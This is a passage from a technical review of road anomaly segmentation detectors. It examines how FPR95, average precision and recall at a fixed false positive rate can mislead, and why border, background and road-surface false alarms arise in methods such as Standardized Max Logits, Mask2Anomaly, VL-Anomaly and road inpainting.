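RbA without outlier data finds 70.5% of the anomalous pixels at a 5% false positive rate. To find 95%, it has to mark 97.3% of the ordinary pixels as anomalous, slightly more than random scores would. JSR-Net has the second-lowest whole-scene FPR95 in the table, but at a 5% false positive rate it finds 5.1% of the anomalous pixels, almost exactly what random scores would find. Choosing a detector by whole-scene FPR95 here would therefore favour DaCUP or JSR-Net, the two that find the fewest anomalous pixels at a 5% false positive rate.

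Training on local images removes most of the problem on the stills. In the in-domain test, RbA with outlier data has an FPR95 of 3.9%. Laskar and colleagues also ran RbA in-domain without outlier data. This version reaches 93.6% recall at a false positive rate of 5%, but raising recall by another 1.4 points, to 95%, raises the false positive rate by 68 points, to 73.4%. Its false positive rate is therefore at most 5% at 90% recall and at least 73.4% at 98% or 99%.

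Many of those missing pixels probably come from a small part of the test set. RbA without outlier data has an FPR95 of 5.6% on the 848 daylight stills and 97.4% on the 132 taken in low light or bad weather. With outlier data, the two figures are 3.4% and 74.4%, but the FPR95 for all the stills together is 3.9%, so a developer who looked only at that would not notice the failure in low light. Average precision would not help much either, because it falls only from 79.6% by day to 75.4% in low light.

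### Where recall stops rising

To find out why the false positive rates were so high, Laskar and colleagues looked at the output of RbA, trained without outlier data, at the threshold for 95% recall. In several images, RbA missed all or part of an anomaly even though it marked most of the image as anomalous.

In the cross-domain tests, the versions of RbA and UNO trained with outlier data both reach 80% recall at a false positive rate of at most 15%. Recall then stops rising while the false positive rate continues to increase, until the threshold reaches a critical point where the detectors pick up anomalies they had missed.

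Anomalies make up 2.18% of all pixels in the stills, and ordinary scenery included in the scoring makes up 89.60%. At these shares, RbA wrongly flags fewer than eight ordinary pixels for each anomalous pixel it detects up to 80% recall. Between 80% and 95% recall, it wrongly flags at least 180 more for each additional anomalous pixel.

The flat stretch also differs from the invented example, where the crate's scores were spread evenly among the background's and recall would climb steadily after 90%. RbA and UNO score the missed objects lower than most ordinary scenery, so lowering the threshold flags a great deal of scenery before it flags any of those objects.

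### Why mask-based detectors lose whole objects

A mask-based detector can miss a whole object when a region of a known class covers it. Suppose the network proposes a road region that extends over a cardboard box. Under the RbA formula, the box's pixels then have the same support for "road" as the asphalt around them, say 0.98, and the same score of −0.75. A threshold above −0.75 detects no part of the box, and lowering it to −0.75 marks both the box and the road as anomalous.

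PixOOD scores each patch of 14 × 14 pixels separately, so an unfamiliar texture can raise the score of a patch on the box even when a segmentation network would label the box as road. But this approach also produces scattered false alarms. Laskar and colleagues observe that pixel-based detectors have no built-in representation of objects and mark many random pixels as anomalous with high confidence. Most of these false alarms lie off the road, so counting only road pixels lowers PixOOD's FPR95 from 73.7% to 5.1%. UNO's falls only from 93.0% to 90.8%, because the missed objects remain in the count.

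This explanation is partly an inference from how the detectors compute their scores, but the results by object size are consistent with it. On the smallest anomalies in the in-domain stills, PixOOD has a component F1 of 22.4% and RbA with outlier data has 11.9%. On the very large ones, PixOOD has 20.3% and RbA 69.9%. Small objects cannot account for all the missed pixels, though. FPR95 counts pixels, and a detector that cannot get past 80% recall misses a fifth of the anomalous area, so it must also be missing some large objects.

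A test by Delić and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of regions, because it adds them to otherwise unchanged detectors. They used SAM3, a model that outlines objects when given a point or a word, to divide each image into segments, and spread an average score over each segment. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, this raised SAFe's average precision from 60.4% to 77.2%, but also raised its FPR95 from 2.5% to 6.7%. Both measures also rose for UNO and PixOOD. Delić and colleagues attribute the higher false positive rates to high scores spreading over ordinary segments.

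They next prompted SAM3 with "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky" and set every pixel it returned to the lowest score in the image. FPR95 fell for UNO and PixOOD but rose for SAFe, from 6.7% to 11.0%. Spreading high scores cannot explain this rise, because the step only lowers scores and so cannot add false positives at a fixed threshold. FPR95 can therefore rise only if the threshold for 95% recall has fallen, which means that some obstacle pixels lay inside the regions SAM3 returned. Average precision rose again, to 81.3%, even though those obstacles became harder to detect.

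Scoring pixels separately does not guarantee that every object gets a usable score. In-domain, DaCUP has an FPR95 of 100% even when only the road is counted, although its average precision there is 85.5%. When it is trained on Cityscapes instead, its FPR95 on the same road pixels is 9.2%, so local training images made the result much worse in this case. Using regions does not always cause the failure either. SAFe, the newest detector, scores locations separately and then applies regions, and its cross-domain FPR95 on the stills is 16.9% for the whole scene and 1.7% for the road. It has far fewer false positives at 95% recall than RbA with outlier data, but its average precision over the whole scene is lower, at 32.1% against 56.4%.

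### Road inpainting and image resynthesis

The same conflict between measures appeared in 2021, when road inpainting had higher average precision than image resynthesis on RoadObstacle21 but ten times its FPR95 (47.1% against 4.7%). Chan and colleagues also found this on LostAndFound, where road inpainting had higher average precision (83.0% against 57.1%) but also higher FPR95 (35.7% against 8.8%).

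A developer choosing by FPR95 would have picked image resynthesis, which missed far more obstacles than road inpainting at a less extreme threshold. With each detector at the threshold that gave its best pixel-wise F1, and with the most lenient overlap requirement, resynthesis missed 286 of the 388 obstacles and inpainting missed 79. Resynthesis also produced more false components, 743 against 580.

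Inpainting gives a few obstacles scores similar to those of plain road, and these obstacles have the same effect as the crate in the invented example. Resynthesis separates obstacles from the road less clearly but gives fewer of them very low scores.

Neither detector was usable at 95% recall, even though their false positive rates (FPR95) differed tenfold. Given RoadObstacle21's ratio of anomalous to normal pixels, a false positive rate of 4.7% corresponds to a precision of about 6%, and 47.1% to about 0.6%. But at its best F1 threshold, inpainting had an F1 of 67.5%, which is possible only if precision and recall both exceed 50%.

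### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Laskar and colleagues report recall at a 5% false positive rate alongside FPR95. A few missed objects do not drastically lower this recall. In the cross-domain stills, UNO finds 79.2% of the anomalous pixels at a 5% false positive rate, even though its FPR95 is 93.0%.

Recall does not identify which pixels a detector misses. A detector with 70% recall could find the middle of every object and miss the edges, which might be enough for braking, or it could miss three objects in ten completely. The images that Laskar and colleagues examined include some objects that were missed completely.

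A 5% false positive rate is very lenient for a measure intended for uses that need high precision. At that rate, RbA without outlier data finds 70.5% of the anomalous pixels on the stills, but only about 26% of the pixels it marks are anomalous. On RoadObstacle21, where obstacles are much rarer, even a detector with perfect recall would have a precision below 6%. A stricter limit, such as 0.1% of road pixels, would be more informative for obstacle detection.

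Setting a detector to 95% recall damages the labelling of the rest of the scene far more than setting it to a 5% false positive rate. Laskar and colleagues compared the class map with the labels using intersection over union (IoU), the area where prediction and label agree divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the known classes. UNO trained on Cityscapes scores 68.1% on the stills before any pixels are rejected as anomalous. The score falls to 65.6% at a 5% false positive rate and to 12.0% at 95% recall, because anomaly marks have by then replaced most of the road, cars and buildings. A high IoU does not show that the detector works, since a detector that never marked anything would leave the score unchanged.

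### Carrying a threshold to another dataset

FPR95 depends on the test labels, so RbA's 97.3% is not the false positive rate a car would have in India with a threshold set on European roads. The same hard objects would have a different effect if the threshold were fixed.

Suppose a maker tests the invented detector on roads where 4% of anomalous pixels score like background, and sets the threshold for 95% recall. The threshold falls within the scores of the easy anomalous pixels, so there are no false positives. The car then drives with the same threshold on roads where 10% of anomalous pixels score like background, while the scores of the easy pixels and the scenery are unchanged. The false positive rate stays at zero and recall falls to about 89%. The FPR95 measured on the new roads would be 50%, but the car would miss obstacles and raise no additional false alarms.

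False alarms would increase if the detector gave unfamiliar scenery higher anomaly scores. FPR95 cannot distinguish this cause from missed objects, because its threshold is set to give 95% recall in either case. A developer could distinguish them by choosing a threshold on one dataset, then measuring recall and the false positive rate at that threshold on another.

Published measurements of this kind are hard to find for road anomaly detectors, but there is a protocol for them in medical imaging. *MIRTO* (2026), which tests anomaly detection in brain scans, sets one threshold on validation scans under a limit on false positives. It matches a second threshold to the test scans and defines the difference in performance as the transfer gap. It uses the second threshold only as a diagnostic, "never as a result that could be used in practice". FPR95 on a road benchmark is also a diagnostic in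 this sense, because its threshold is matched to the test data.

Some road detectors already include a step that would make such a test easy. To separate individual objects, Delić and colleagues choose a threshold on validation images and keep it for the test, though they do not report how much the result would have changed with a threshold fitted to the test images. PixOOD goes further and calibrates its scores on ordinary images. As de Martino and colleagues explain, it computes, for each class, the fraction of that class's training patches that fit the class no better than the new patch does. It then subtracts the highest of these fractions from one to get the anomaly score. A threshold of 0.99 should therefore mark at most about 1% of patches from scenery like the training images, but this limit does not apply to an Indian shopfront that resembles nothing in Cityscapes.

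## False alarms at object boundaries and in the background

Lowering the threshold to reach 95% recall causes false alarms first on the ordinary pixels with the highest anomaly scores. Many of these pixels lie where two known classes meet, such as the outline of a car against the road. Others lie in the background, on unusual-looking trees, sky or buildings. Tests of remedies for these two kinds of false alarm give some idea of how much each kind contributes to the false positive rate.

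### Why the border between two known classes looks anomalous

Take a row of pixels running from a car onto the road, and let d = f(car) − f(road) be the difference between the two raw class scores. If every other class is negligible, softmax gives p(car) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), and the score based on the highest class probability is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

Between the car and the road, d changes from a large positive value to a large negative one, passing through zero. At zero, each class has a probability of 0.5 and the anomaly score reaches 0.5. This happens even when the network recognises both the car and the road correctly.

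The high-scoring strip is wider where d changes more slowly, and a coarse feature grid slows that change. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used a network that computes features at one position for every 8 × 8 block of pixels, so a 2048 × 1024 image becomes a 256 × 128 grid. Enlarging the grid to full size fills the gaps with intermediate values. If d falls from 8 to −8 across one block, it changes by 2 per pixel. The score exceeds a threshold δ wherever |d| < ln((1 − δ) / δ), which gives the widths below.

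| Threshold | Width of the contour if d changes by 2 per pixel | Width if d changes by 0.5 per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 pixels | 8.8 pixels |
| 0.01 | 4.6 pixels | 18.4 pixels |
| 0.001 | 6.9 pixels | 27.6 pixels |

The false alarms therefore form a thin contour around the car, and this contour thickens as the threshold drops. A kerb probably gives a wider contour, because road and pavement look alike and d changes slowly between them. On a distant pole narrower than one grid block, d may never reach a high value, so the whole pole can score like a border.

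Hand-drawn labels probably add to the effect. If annotators draw the edge of a car slightly too far out in some training images and slightly too far inward in others, the network learns from contradictory examples. When pixels that look the same are labeled "car" 60% of the time and "road" 40%, the usual training loss is lowest if the network outputs those proportions. The network then scores the pixels at 0.4, and more training on the same labels would not lower the score.

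Discarding small components does not reliably remove these contours. A contour 2.2 pixels wide around a car with a 400-pixel outline covers 880 pixels, so it would exceed the 500-pixel minimum that Chan and colleagues use for RoadAnomaly21.

Contours can still account for only a limited part of a high false positive rate. If the borders between classes in a 2048 × 1024 image have a total length of 10,000 pixels, a contour 2.2 pixels wide would cover about 1% of the image, and the widest contour in the table would cover about 13%. Jung and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 45.6% for maximum softmax on the validation images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound, so most of its false positives probably lie away from the borders. The best detector on the anomaly track has an FPR95 of 2.0%, and thin contours could account for nearly all of its false positives.

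### Standardized Max Logits

Jung and colleagues take the highest raw class score at each pixel, called the max logit, and convert it to an anomaly score in three steps. None of the steps requires outlier data or retraining the network.

The first step corrects for differences between classes. Jung and colleagues found that max logits have a different typical range for each predicted class. Suppose pixels labelled "road" usually have a max logit near 20 and pixels labelled "train" one near 10. An obstacle that the network mistakes for road might get 12, which makes it look more familiar than a real train. To put the classes on one scale, the method computes the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the max logits over all training pixels that the network assigns to class c. For a new pixel with max logit L and predicted class c, the standardized value is

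S = (L − μ_c) / σ_c

and the anomaly score is −S. With standard deviations of 3 for road and 2 for train, the obstacle's anomaly score is 2.7 and the real train's is 0.

In the second step, the software finds every pixel within 8 pixels of a change in the predicted class, measured as horizontal plus vertical distance. It replaces the score of each of these border pixels with the average score of any non-border pixels in the surrounding 3 × 3 window. It then repeats this with distances of 6, 4 and 2 pixels, so that scores from the interior spread towards the border.

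The third step smooths the whole score map with a 7 × 7 filter whose sampling points are 6 pixels apart, so the filter spans 37 pixels. This removes isolated high scores but can also remove small obstacles, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. When the filter is centered on a pixel of an obstacle up to 6 pixels across, all the other sampling points fall outside the obstacle. The pixel's own score then has a weight of only about 16%, and the scores of its surroundings make up the rest.

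Jung and colleagues tested the steps on the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound.

| Anomaly score | FPR95 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 38.13% | 18.77% |
| Standardized | 15.46% | 27.61% |
| Standardized, borders replaced | 14.58% | 31.63% |
| Standardized, smoothed | 15.65% | 36.00% |
| Standardized, borders replaced, smoothed | 14.53% | 36.55% |

Standardization lowers FPR95 by 22.7 percentage points, out of a total reduction of 23.6. Replacing the border scores lowers it by another 0.9 points, removing about 6% of the remaining false positives. Smoothing without the border step slightly increases FPR95, which Jung and colleagues suggest is because high border scores leak into the interiors of known objects.

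The border step has a larger effect on average precision, which rises by 4 points. Average precision is sensitive to the highest-scoring ordinary pixels, because the detector flags them along with the easiest anomalies. Borders therefore seem to cause many of the false alarms at moderate recall, while most of those at 95% recall seem to come from wider areas. However, the 0.9 points may understate the role of borders. Obstacles have borders too, and if the step lowers the scores there, the threshold must fall to keep recall at 95%, which adds false positives elsewhere.

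Border replacement and smoothing depend on standardization. When Jung and colleagues applied these two steps to max logits without standardizing them, FPR95 rose by 2.6 points. With maximum softmax, it rose by 3.2 points. They explain that the same max logit means different things in different classes, so averaging neighbouring pixels can combine values that aren't on the same scale.

Jung and colleagues also applied the threshold for 95% recall on Fishyscapes LostAndFound to the Cityscapes validation images. Rejecting the pixels flagged as anomalous lowered the mean IoU of the known classes from 80.3% to 19.2% with maximum softmax, 26.2% with max logits, and 68.7% with their complete method. The result is useful because the threshold came from a different dataset, although Cityscapes is also the network's training set and LostAndFound was recorded with a similar camera setup.

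Class statistics from Cityscapes may not fit less familiar roads. On the obstacle track, standardized max logits has an FPR95 of 36.8%, compared with 16.6% for maximum softmax. If unfamiliar asphalt has lower max logits than Cityscapes asphalt, it gets a higher anomaly score.

### Why RbA marks fewer borders

The softmax probabilities in a per-pixel network always add up to one, so they do not directly show whether a pixel fits two known classes or none. In a mask-based network, a pixel's scores across regions do not have to add up to one. Both the car region and the road region can include a pixel at the edge of a car, and no region has to include a pixel on an unfamiliar object.

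Nayal and colleagues tested how independently the regions work. They found that most queries, the learned vectors that each produce one region, specialise in one class. On its own, such a query segmented its class about as well as it did alongside the others, except for rare classes such as train, truck and bus. They then grouped pixels by how strongly the regions supported each class. Known objects had strong support for one class, borders had moderate support for two, ambiguous background had weak support for several, and anomalies had almost no support for any.

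RbA's sum over all classes keeps ambiguous background from looking anomalous, as it does for border pixels in the earlier kerb example. If a patch of distant clutter has support of 0.15 for each of five classes, a score based only on the highest class uses just 0.15, so the patch looks nearly unknown. RbA gives the patch −0.74, almost the same as the −0.75 of a pixel in the middle of the road.

The sum can hide real anomalies for the same reason. If a horse-drawn cart gets support of 0.2 for each of "person", "bicycle", "car" and "truck", its RbA score is −0.79, so it looks more familiar than plain road.

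Using a mask-based network does not by itself remove border alarms. Nayal and colleagues also trained PEBAL and DenseHybrid on this network, and in their example images, both still mark borders and known objects that RbA leaves unmarked. PEBAL's false positive rate is close to RbA's on RoadAnomaly (7.2% against 6.9%) but about four times as high on Fishyscapes LostAndFound (25.6% against 6.3%). The three detectors also use different training losses, so the gap cannot be attributed to border alarms alone.

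### Mask2Anomaly's refinement mask

Mask2Anomaly excludes most of the background from detection. In *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) divide a scene into "things" (countable objects such as cars and people) and "stuff" (regions with no definite shape, such as sky, vegetation and road). They assume that unknown objects are things and often stand on the road, so they remove anomaly scores from all stuff except road.

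Their basic score is f(x) = 1 − max L_k(x), where L_k(x) is the support for class k at pixel x and the maximum is over the known classes. The refined score is

f_r(x) = R(x) · f(x)

R(x) = Σ C_n · [M_n(x) > 0.5], with the sum running over all regions

The bracket equals 1 if pixel x belongs to region n and 0 otherwise. C_n equals 1 if the region's most probable class is a thing or road and has a probability above 0.95, and 0 otherwise. For example, a pixel in a confident car region keeps its score, while a pixel that belongs only to a sky region gets zero.

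This removes both sides of the border between a building and the sky. Where a parked car stands in front of a building, it removes only the building's side of the border. Where the car's wheels meet the road, both sides can remain.

On the validation images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound, the refinement mask reduced FPR95 from 24.07% to 9.46%, while average precision rose only from 68.95% to 69.41%. The mask can only lower scores, so the threshold for 95% recall cannot have risen. At least 14.6 of the original 24.1 percentage points, or 61% of the false positives, must therefore have been in areas where the mask lowered the scores. This is stronger evidence than example images, but it does not show how many of these false positives were at the borders of background regions and how many were inside them.

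Rai and colleagues also tried the opposite filter, which removes things and keeps stuff, and FPR95 rose to 39.11%. They take this to confirm that anomalies tend to belong to the "things" category. But if either filter had set the scores of more than 5% of the anomalous pixels to zero, reaching 95% recall would have required a threshold of zero, which marks every pixel in the dataset as anomalous and gives an FPR95 of 100%. Provided the opposite filter also works by setting scores to zero, at least 90% of the anomalous pixels survived both filters, so most of them must have been in areas predicted as road or outside every region. The refinement mask seems to work on this dataset mainly because the obstacles stand on the road, which both filters leave alone.

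The mask would remove an anomaly that the network predicts as vegetation, such as a deer in front of a hedge. The deer's score becomes zero, so it can't be detected at any threshold without marking the entire image. Without the mask, it might still have been detected at a lower threshold. The mask would also remove a sheet of plywood misclassified as a wall, even if it lay in the car's lane.

Rai and colleagues write that the mask is zero in unwanted stuff regions and one everywhere else, but the formula also gives zero to any pixel outside every confident thing or road region. Those pixels could belong to an unfamiliar object. Given the 9.46%, the mask can't have removed more than 5% of the anomalous pixels on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, but the loss could be larger where anomalies stand away from the road.

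False alarms also occur on the road itself. Rai and colleagues show Mask2Anomaly marking a pothole as an anomaly, which they count as a failure. In ISSU, where deep potholes are labelled as anomalies, the same detection could count as correct.

### The claimed 60% reduction in false positives

Rai and colleagues state that Mask2Anomaly reduces the false positive rate, averaged over the first five test sets below, by 60% compared with the previous best method, DenseHybrid. This figure is for the whole system, including its changes to the network and its training on outlier data, not for the refinement mask alone. *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, added LostAndFound to the test sets.

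| Test set | DenseHybrid FPR95 | Mask2Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 63.97% | 13.45% |
| Anomaly track | 9.81% | 14.60% |
| Obstacle track | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 3.97% | 4.36% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 5.95% | 0.82% |
| Average of these five | 16.79% | 6.68% |
| LostAndFound | 2.12% | 5.75% |

The whole reduction in the five-set average comes from RoadAnomaly, which has 60 images, because the two detectors' rates on the other four sets add up to almost the same total. With LostAndFound included, the average reduction is about 54%, although the text of the extended version still gives 60%. If RoadAnomaly is then left out, Mask2Anomaly has the higher average rate, 5.1% against 4.4%.

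The refinement mask may account for little of the improvement even on RoadAnomaly. When Nayal and colleagues applied DenseHybrid's method to a mask-based network, its FPR95 on RoadAnomaly was 12.3%, slightly below Mask2Anomaly's 13.45%. They used a larger network than Rai and colleagues did, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that much of DenseHybrid's 63.97% was due to its older network.

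### Trees and sky: what VL-Anomaly changes

He et al. argue that detectors that rely on visual resemblance, including mask-based ones such as Mask2Anomaly, produce false alarms on trees and sky that look unlike the training examples. The same reasoning applies to an unusual building façade. VL-Anomaly still searches these areas for anomalies, but adds evidence about what they are.

The extra evidence comes from CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors that can be compared directly. VL-Anomaly starts with a text vector for each of the 19 class names. During training, an added module learns to bring a pixel's visual features closer to the text for its correct class and further from the other 18. It does the same for whole regions. The detector then combines three measures of support for each class k:

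s = 1 − max (0.7 · S_conf(k) + 0.2 · S_text(k) + 0.1 · S_img(k)), with the maximum taken over the classes

S_conf is the segmentation network's confidence, S_text is the similarity between the local features and the class text, and S_img is the similarity between the entire image and the class text. Suppose a cloud and a dog both have a highest confidence of 0.5, the cloud for "sky" and the dog for "person". The cloud's text and image similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 lower its anomaly score to 0.39, while the dog's similarities of 0.2 and 0.3 raise its score to 0.58. Confidence alone could not separate the two, but a threshold of 0.5 on the anomaly score does.

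S_img has the same value for every pixel in an image, so it can only make "sky" somewhat more plausible everywhere, including on an anomaly.

He and colleagues attribute VL-Anomaly's lower false positive rates mainly to fewer false alarms in the background, but the reduction relative to Mask2Anomaly largely disappears when both detectors are compared on the same kind of images. The 14.6% they list for Mask2Anomaly on the anomaly track is a test-set result, whereas VL-Anomaly's 3.5% probably comes from validation images. In *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation (Supplementary Material)*, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues report an FPR95 of 3.3% for Mask2Anomaly on those validation images.

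| Images | Mask2Anomaly FPR95 | VL-Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track, validation | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Obstacle track, validation | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Fishyscapes Static, validation | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, validation | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| RoadAnomaly | 13.2% | 12.9% |

VL-Anomaly has a higher rate in three rows and a lower rate in two. The differences are also small compared with the effect of retraining. When Rai and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly with a second random selection of 300 outlier images, its FPR95 on Fishyscapes LostAndFound rose from 9.5% to 13.5%.

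The same mismatch probably affects the ablation in which VL-Anomaly appeared to raise both FPR95 and average precision on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, because the starting values match Mask2Anomaly's published test results. Mask2Anomaly's validation results are 9.5% FPR95 and 69.4% average precision, compared with 8.4% and 69.5% for the full VL-Anomaly design. The full design therefore probably lowered FPR95 by about one point and left average precision almost unchanged.

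The later steps of that ablation are more informative because they appear to use the same images. A simple version with hand-written text prompts had an FPR95 of 13.4%. Replacing its alignment module with the one described above lowered this to 9.2%, and adding the whole-image similarity lowered it to 8.4%. Aligning only whole regions with the text gave 16.7%, while aligning only pixels gave 9.1%, so most of the benefit comes from the pixel level. Some ways of using text therefore work better than others, but these results are not evidence that text reduces false alarms on trees or sky.

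He and colleagues offer as evidence for that claim heat maps of selected images, in which VL-Anomaly scores trees and other vegetation lower than Mask2Anomaly does. They scaled all the maps to the same range, so a bright patch is not necessarily above the threshold for 95% recall. They also say they trained their copy of Mask2Anomaly without the refinement mask stage. If the heat maps come from a version without that mask, the comparison omits the part of Mask2Anomaly designed to remove these false alarms.

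Jung and colleagues' pictures are more useful because they show exactly which pixels each detector marks at 95% recall. But a few images cannot establish what share of all false positives lies near a border, and the ablations report only one false positive rate for all counted pixels. Researchers could measure this share on the ISSU stills, which have labels for both known classes and anomalies. They would need to compare it with the share of all ordinary pixels that lie within the same distance of a border, since a crowded street has far more border than an empty road.

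## False alarms on shadows, road markings and unusual examples of known classes

A driving system can disregard an alarm on a tree beside the road, but an alarm on the asphalt ahead falls where a real obstacle would be. Shadows, painted markings, repairs, manhole covers and water can make ordinary road look different from the road in the training images. Unusual-looking cars and people cause false alarms for the same reason, although the driving system may well need to brake for them. Researchers have measured how rough surfaces, snow and altered scenes affect the false positive rate, but the evidence below on shadows, markings and manhole covers is mainly example images.

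### Why ordinary road can look anomalous

Cityscapes labels shadows and lane markings as road, and its training images contain many of both, but only from certain European streets. A shadow darkens the asphalt and can end in a sharp edge that resembles the outline of a dark object. Plain white lines are common in training, but a worn arrow or a coloured symbol from another country may be rare. A patch of new asphalt differs in shade and grain from the surrounding surface. Wet asphalt reflects the sky, headlights and buildings, so its pixels can have features of several classes. A manhole cover is compact and has its own texture, like an object lying on the road.

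In *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026) show a manhole cover that their detector wrongly marks as an anomaly before filtering. They list lane markings and shadow edges as causes of the same error, but do not report how many false alarms each causes. Shadows can also make a detector miss an obstacle. In an image from *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, a segmentation network classifies an obstacle next to a vehicle's shadow as background, so the detector, which searches only the road, misses it.

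The obstacle track counts these false alarms, because Chan and colleagues labelled all drivable road "not obstacle", including areas that look different from the rest. But shadows and markings have no separate labels, so nobody can tell how much of the FPR95 comes from each. The lowest FPR95 on that track is 0.04%, so the detector that achieved it can have raised few of these false alarms on those roads.

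Some results cover unfamiliar road surfaces as a whole. Road Obstacles, a dataset collected for work on the erasing method, has 160 images with more varied surfaces than LostAndFound, and its evaluation counted only pixels on the road. Embedding density, which measures how common a pixel's features are in Cityscapes, had an FPR95 of 6.7% on the Fishyscapes LostAndFound test images and 27.8% on the daylight images of Road Obstacles. Its average precision fell from 71.7% to 2.3%, so a large amount of ordinary road must have scored higher than the obstacles. Among other detectors, one that scores the entropy of the class probabilities had a lower FPR95 on Road Obstacles than on LostAndFound (10.9% against 29.4%), perhaps because the obstacles also differ between the two sets.

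### Erasing the road and comparing it with the original

The erasing method compares each part of the road with its own surroundings, to avoid comparing a new road with the roads in Cityscapes. It moves a window of 200 × 200 pixels across the road and erases the road area inside it, and an inpainting network fills the gap using the surrounding 400 × 400 region. If the window covers only part of an obstacle, the network may rebuild the obstacle from the part left visible. Successive windows therefore overlap by 70%, which makes it likely that at least one covers the whole obstacle.

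Each pixel then has several inpainted versions, which the software averages. A version's weight is proportional to

w = 1 − (2/s) · max(|Δu|, |Δv|)

where s is the window's width and Δu and Δv are the pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the window's centre. With a 200-pixel window, a version from 25 pixels off centre has a weight of 0.75 and one from 75 pixels off centre has 0.25.

Inpainting should remove an obstacle from the image, but it also changes parts of the ordinary road. The inpainting network may fail to continue a painted arrow, and the averaging smooths out the grain of the asphalt. If the software simply subtracts the colours of the inpainted image from those of the original, these changes cause false alarms.

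The developers therefore trained a discrepancy network to identify which differences matter. It extracts features from the photograph and the inpainted image, compares them at each position, and gives every road pixel an anomaly score. For training, the developers cut people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs out of Cityscapes images and pasted small ones onto the road. They then retrained the network with parts of the method changed or removed.

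| Version | FPR95, Road Obstacles in daylight | FPR95, Fishyscapes LostAndFound validation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Colour difference, no discrepancy network | 40.2% | 48.4% |
| Discrepancy network, no inpainting | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Image resynthesis in place of inpainting | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| No noise added in training | 14.8% | 3.1% |
| No blurring | 2.2% | 4.2% |

The discrepancy network matters far more than the inpainting. When it received a second copy of the photograph instead of the inpainted image, its FPR95 was only half a point higher on Road Obstacles and slightly lower on Fishyscapes LostAndFound. It had evidently learned to recognise small objects on a road without a comparison image. Inpainting did raise average precision on Road Obstacles, from 81.9% to 84.7%.

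The test without added noise provides the best evidence here that rough asphalt causes false alarms. Pasted objects have unnaturally sharp edges, so the network can learn to treat any fine detail as a sign of an obstacle. To prevent this, the developers blurred the training images and added noise at two scales to imitate coarse asphalt. Without the noise, FPR95 rose from 2.3% to 14.8% on Road Obstacles but did not change on the mostly smooth roads of Fishyscapes LostAndFound. Changes in the obstacles' scores could explain some of the rise, but they would probably have appeared on the smooth roads too.

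Snow raised the rate further. On 55 images from one snowfall, the complete method had an FPR95 of 10.8%. The FPR95 of a detector trained on pasted objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 0.9% in daylight to 54.0% in snow. Some of these errors may not come from the road surface, since snowflakes in the air can cause false alarms and drops on the lens can hide parts of the image. The noise and blurring made the method worse in the snow, so training for rough asphalt did not prepare it for bad weather in general.

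Road inpainting also depends on finding the road. On the Fishyscapes LostAndFound test images, its FPR95 was 1.0% when the road outline came from the labels and 99.1% when it came from a segmentation network. The network's outline left out some obstacles. Anything outside the outline gets an anomaly score of zero, so no useful threshold could reach 95% recall. The same problem may partly explain the method's high FPR95 on RoadObstacle21, even though 105 of that dataset's images come from Road Obstacles.

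The paper argues that such misses are safe because a car will not plan a path outside the road it has detected. For the same reason, a car might stop or swerve needlessly when the segmentation network mistakes a shadow for something other than road. The detector's false positive rate would not include that error.

### Filtering by size and depth

Varghese and colleagues look for false alarms after a detector has marked them. Their detector uses SAM 2, an earlier version of the SAM3 model, without any extra training. They give it three points low in the image as examples of road, two points higher up as examples of what is not road, and a box around the lower 70% of the image. SAM 2 returns a raw road score ℓ for each pixel, which becomes an anomaly score:

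s = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ))

A road score of 5 gives a pixel an anomaly score of 0.007, and a road score of −5 gives it 0.993. FPR95 depends heavily on the choice of prompts. On Street Obstacle Sequences, a set of 20 videos, it was 100% with a single road point, 4.47% with all five points and 0.22% with the box added. On LostAndFound, the same prompts gave 11.30%, 4.88% and 3.20%.

The software then marks every pixel above a fixed threshold of 0.5, groups the marked pixels into components and applies four filters in turn. The table gives the component F1 after each filter.

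| Filter | Intended to remove | F1, Street Obstacle Sequences | F1, LostAndFound | Real obstacles it could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the road mask by 10 pixels | Thin strips along kerbs and guardrails | 2.93% | 48.87% | Small objects at the road's edge |
| Drop components of 500 pixels or more that touch the bottom of the image | The car's own bonnet | 2.91% | 49.14% | Objects just in front of the car |
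| Drop components under 200 pixels | Specks of asphalt texture | 23.02% | 48.89% | Distant objects |
| Drop components level with the road | Markings, manhole covers, shadow edges | 33.65% | 49.58% | Flat debris |

The size filter made the largest difference on Street Obstacle Sequences, which suggests that most of the false components there were very small. On LostAndFound it slightly lowered F1, so it must also have removed parts of some correct detections, since removing a false component can only raise F1. The depth filter raised F1 by 10.6 points on Street Obstacle Sequences but by only 0.7 on LostAndFound.

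None of the four filters changes FPR95, because they act on components rather than pixel scores. The improvements at a threshold of 0.5 do not show how well the filters would work at 95% recall, where a lower threshold could join many small false alarms into large ones. Even after filtering, on average only 45.7% of a marked region's area lay on an obstacle in RoadObstacle21.

The depth filter uses Depth Anything V2, a model that estimates relative depth from a single image. It scales the values from 0 to 1, with higher values for nearer surfaces. For each component, the software compares the median depth inside it with the median of a ring of road around it:

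Δ = |median depth of component − median depth of ring|

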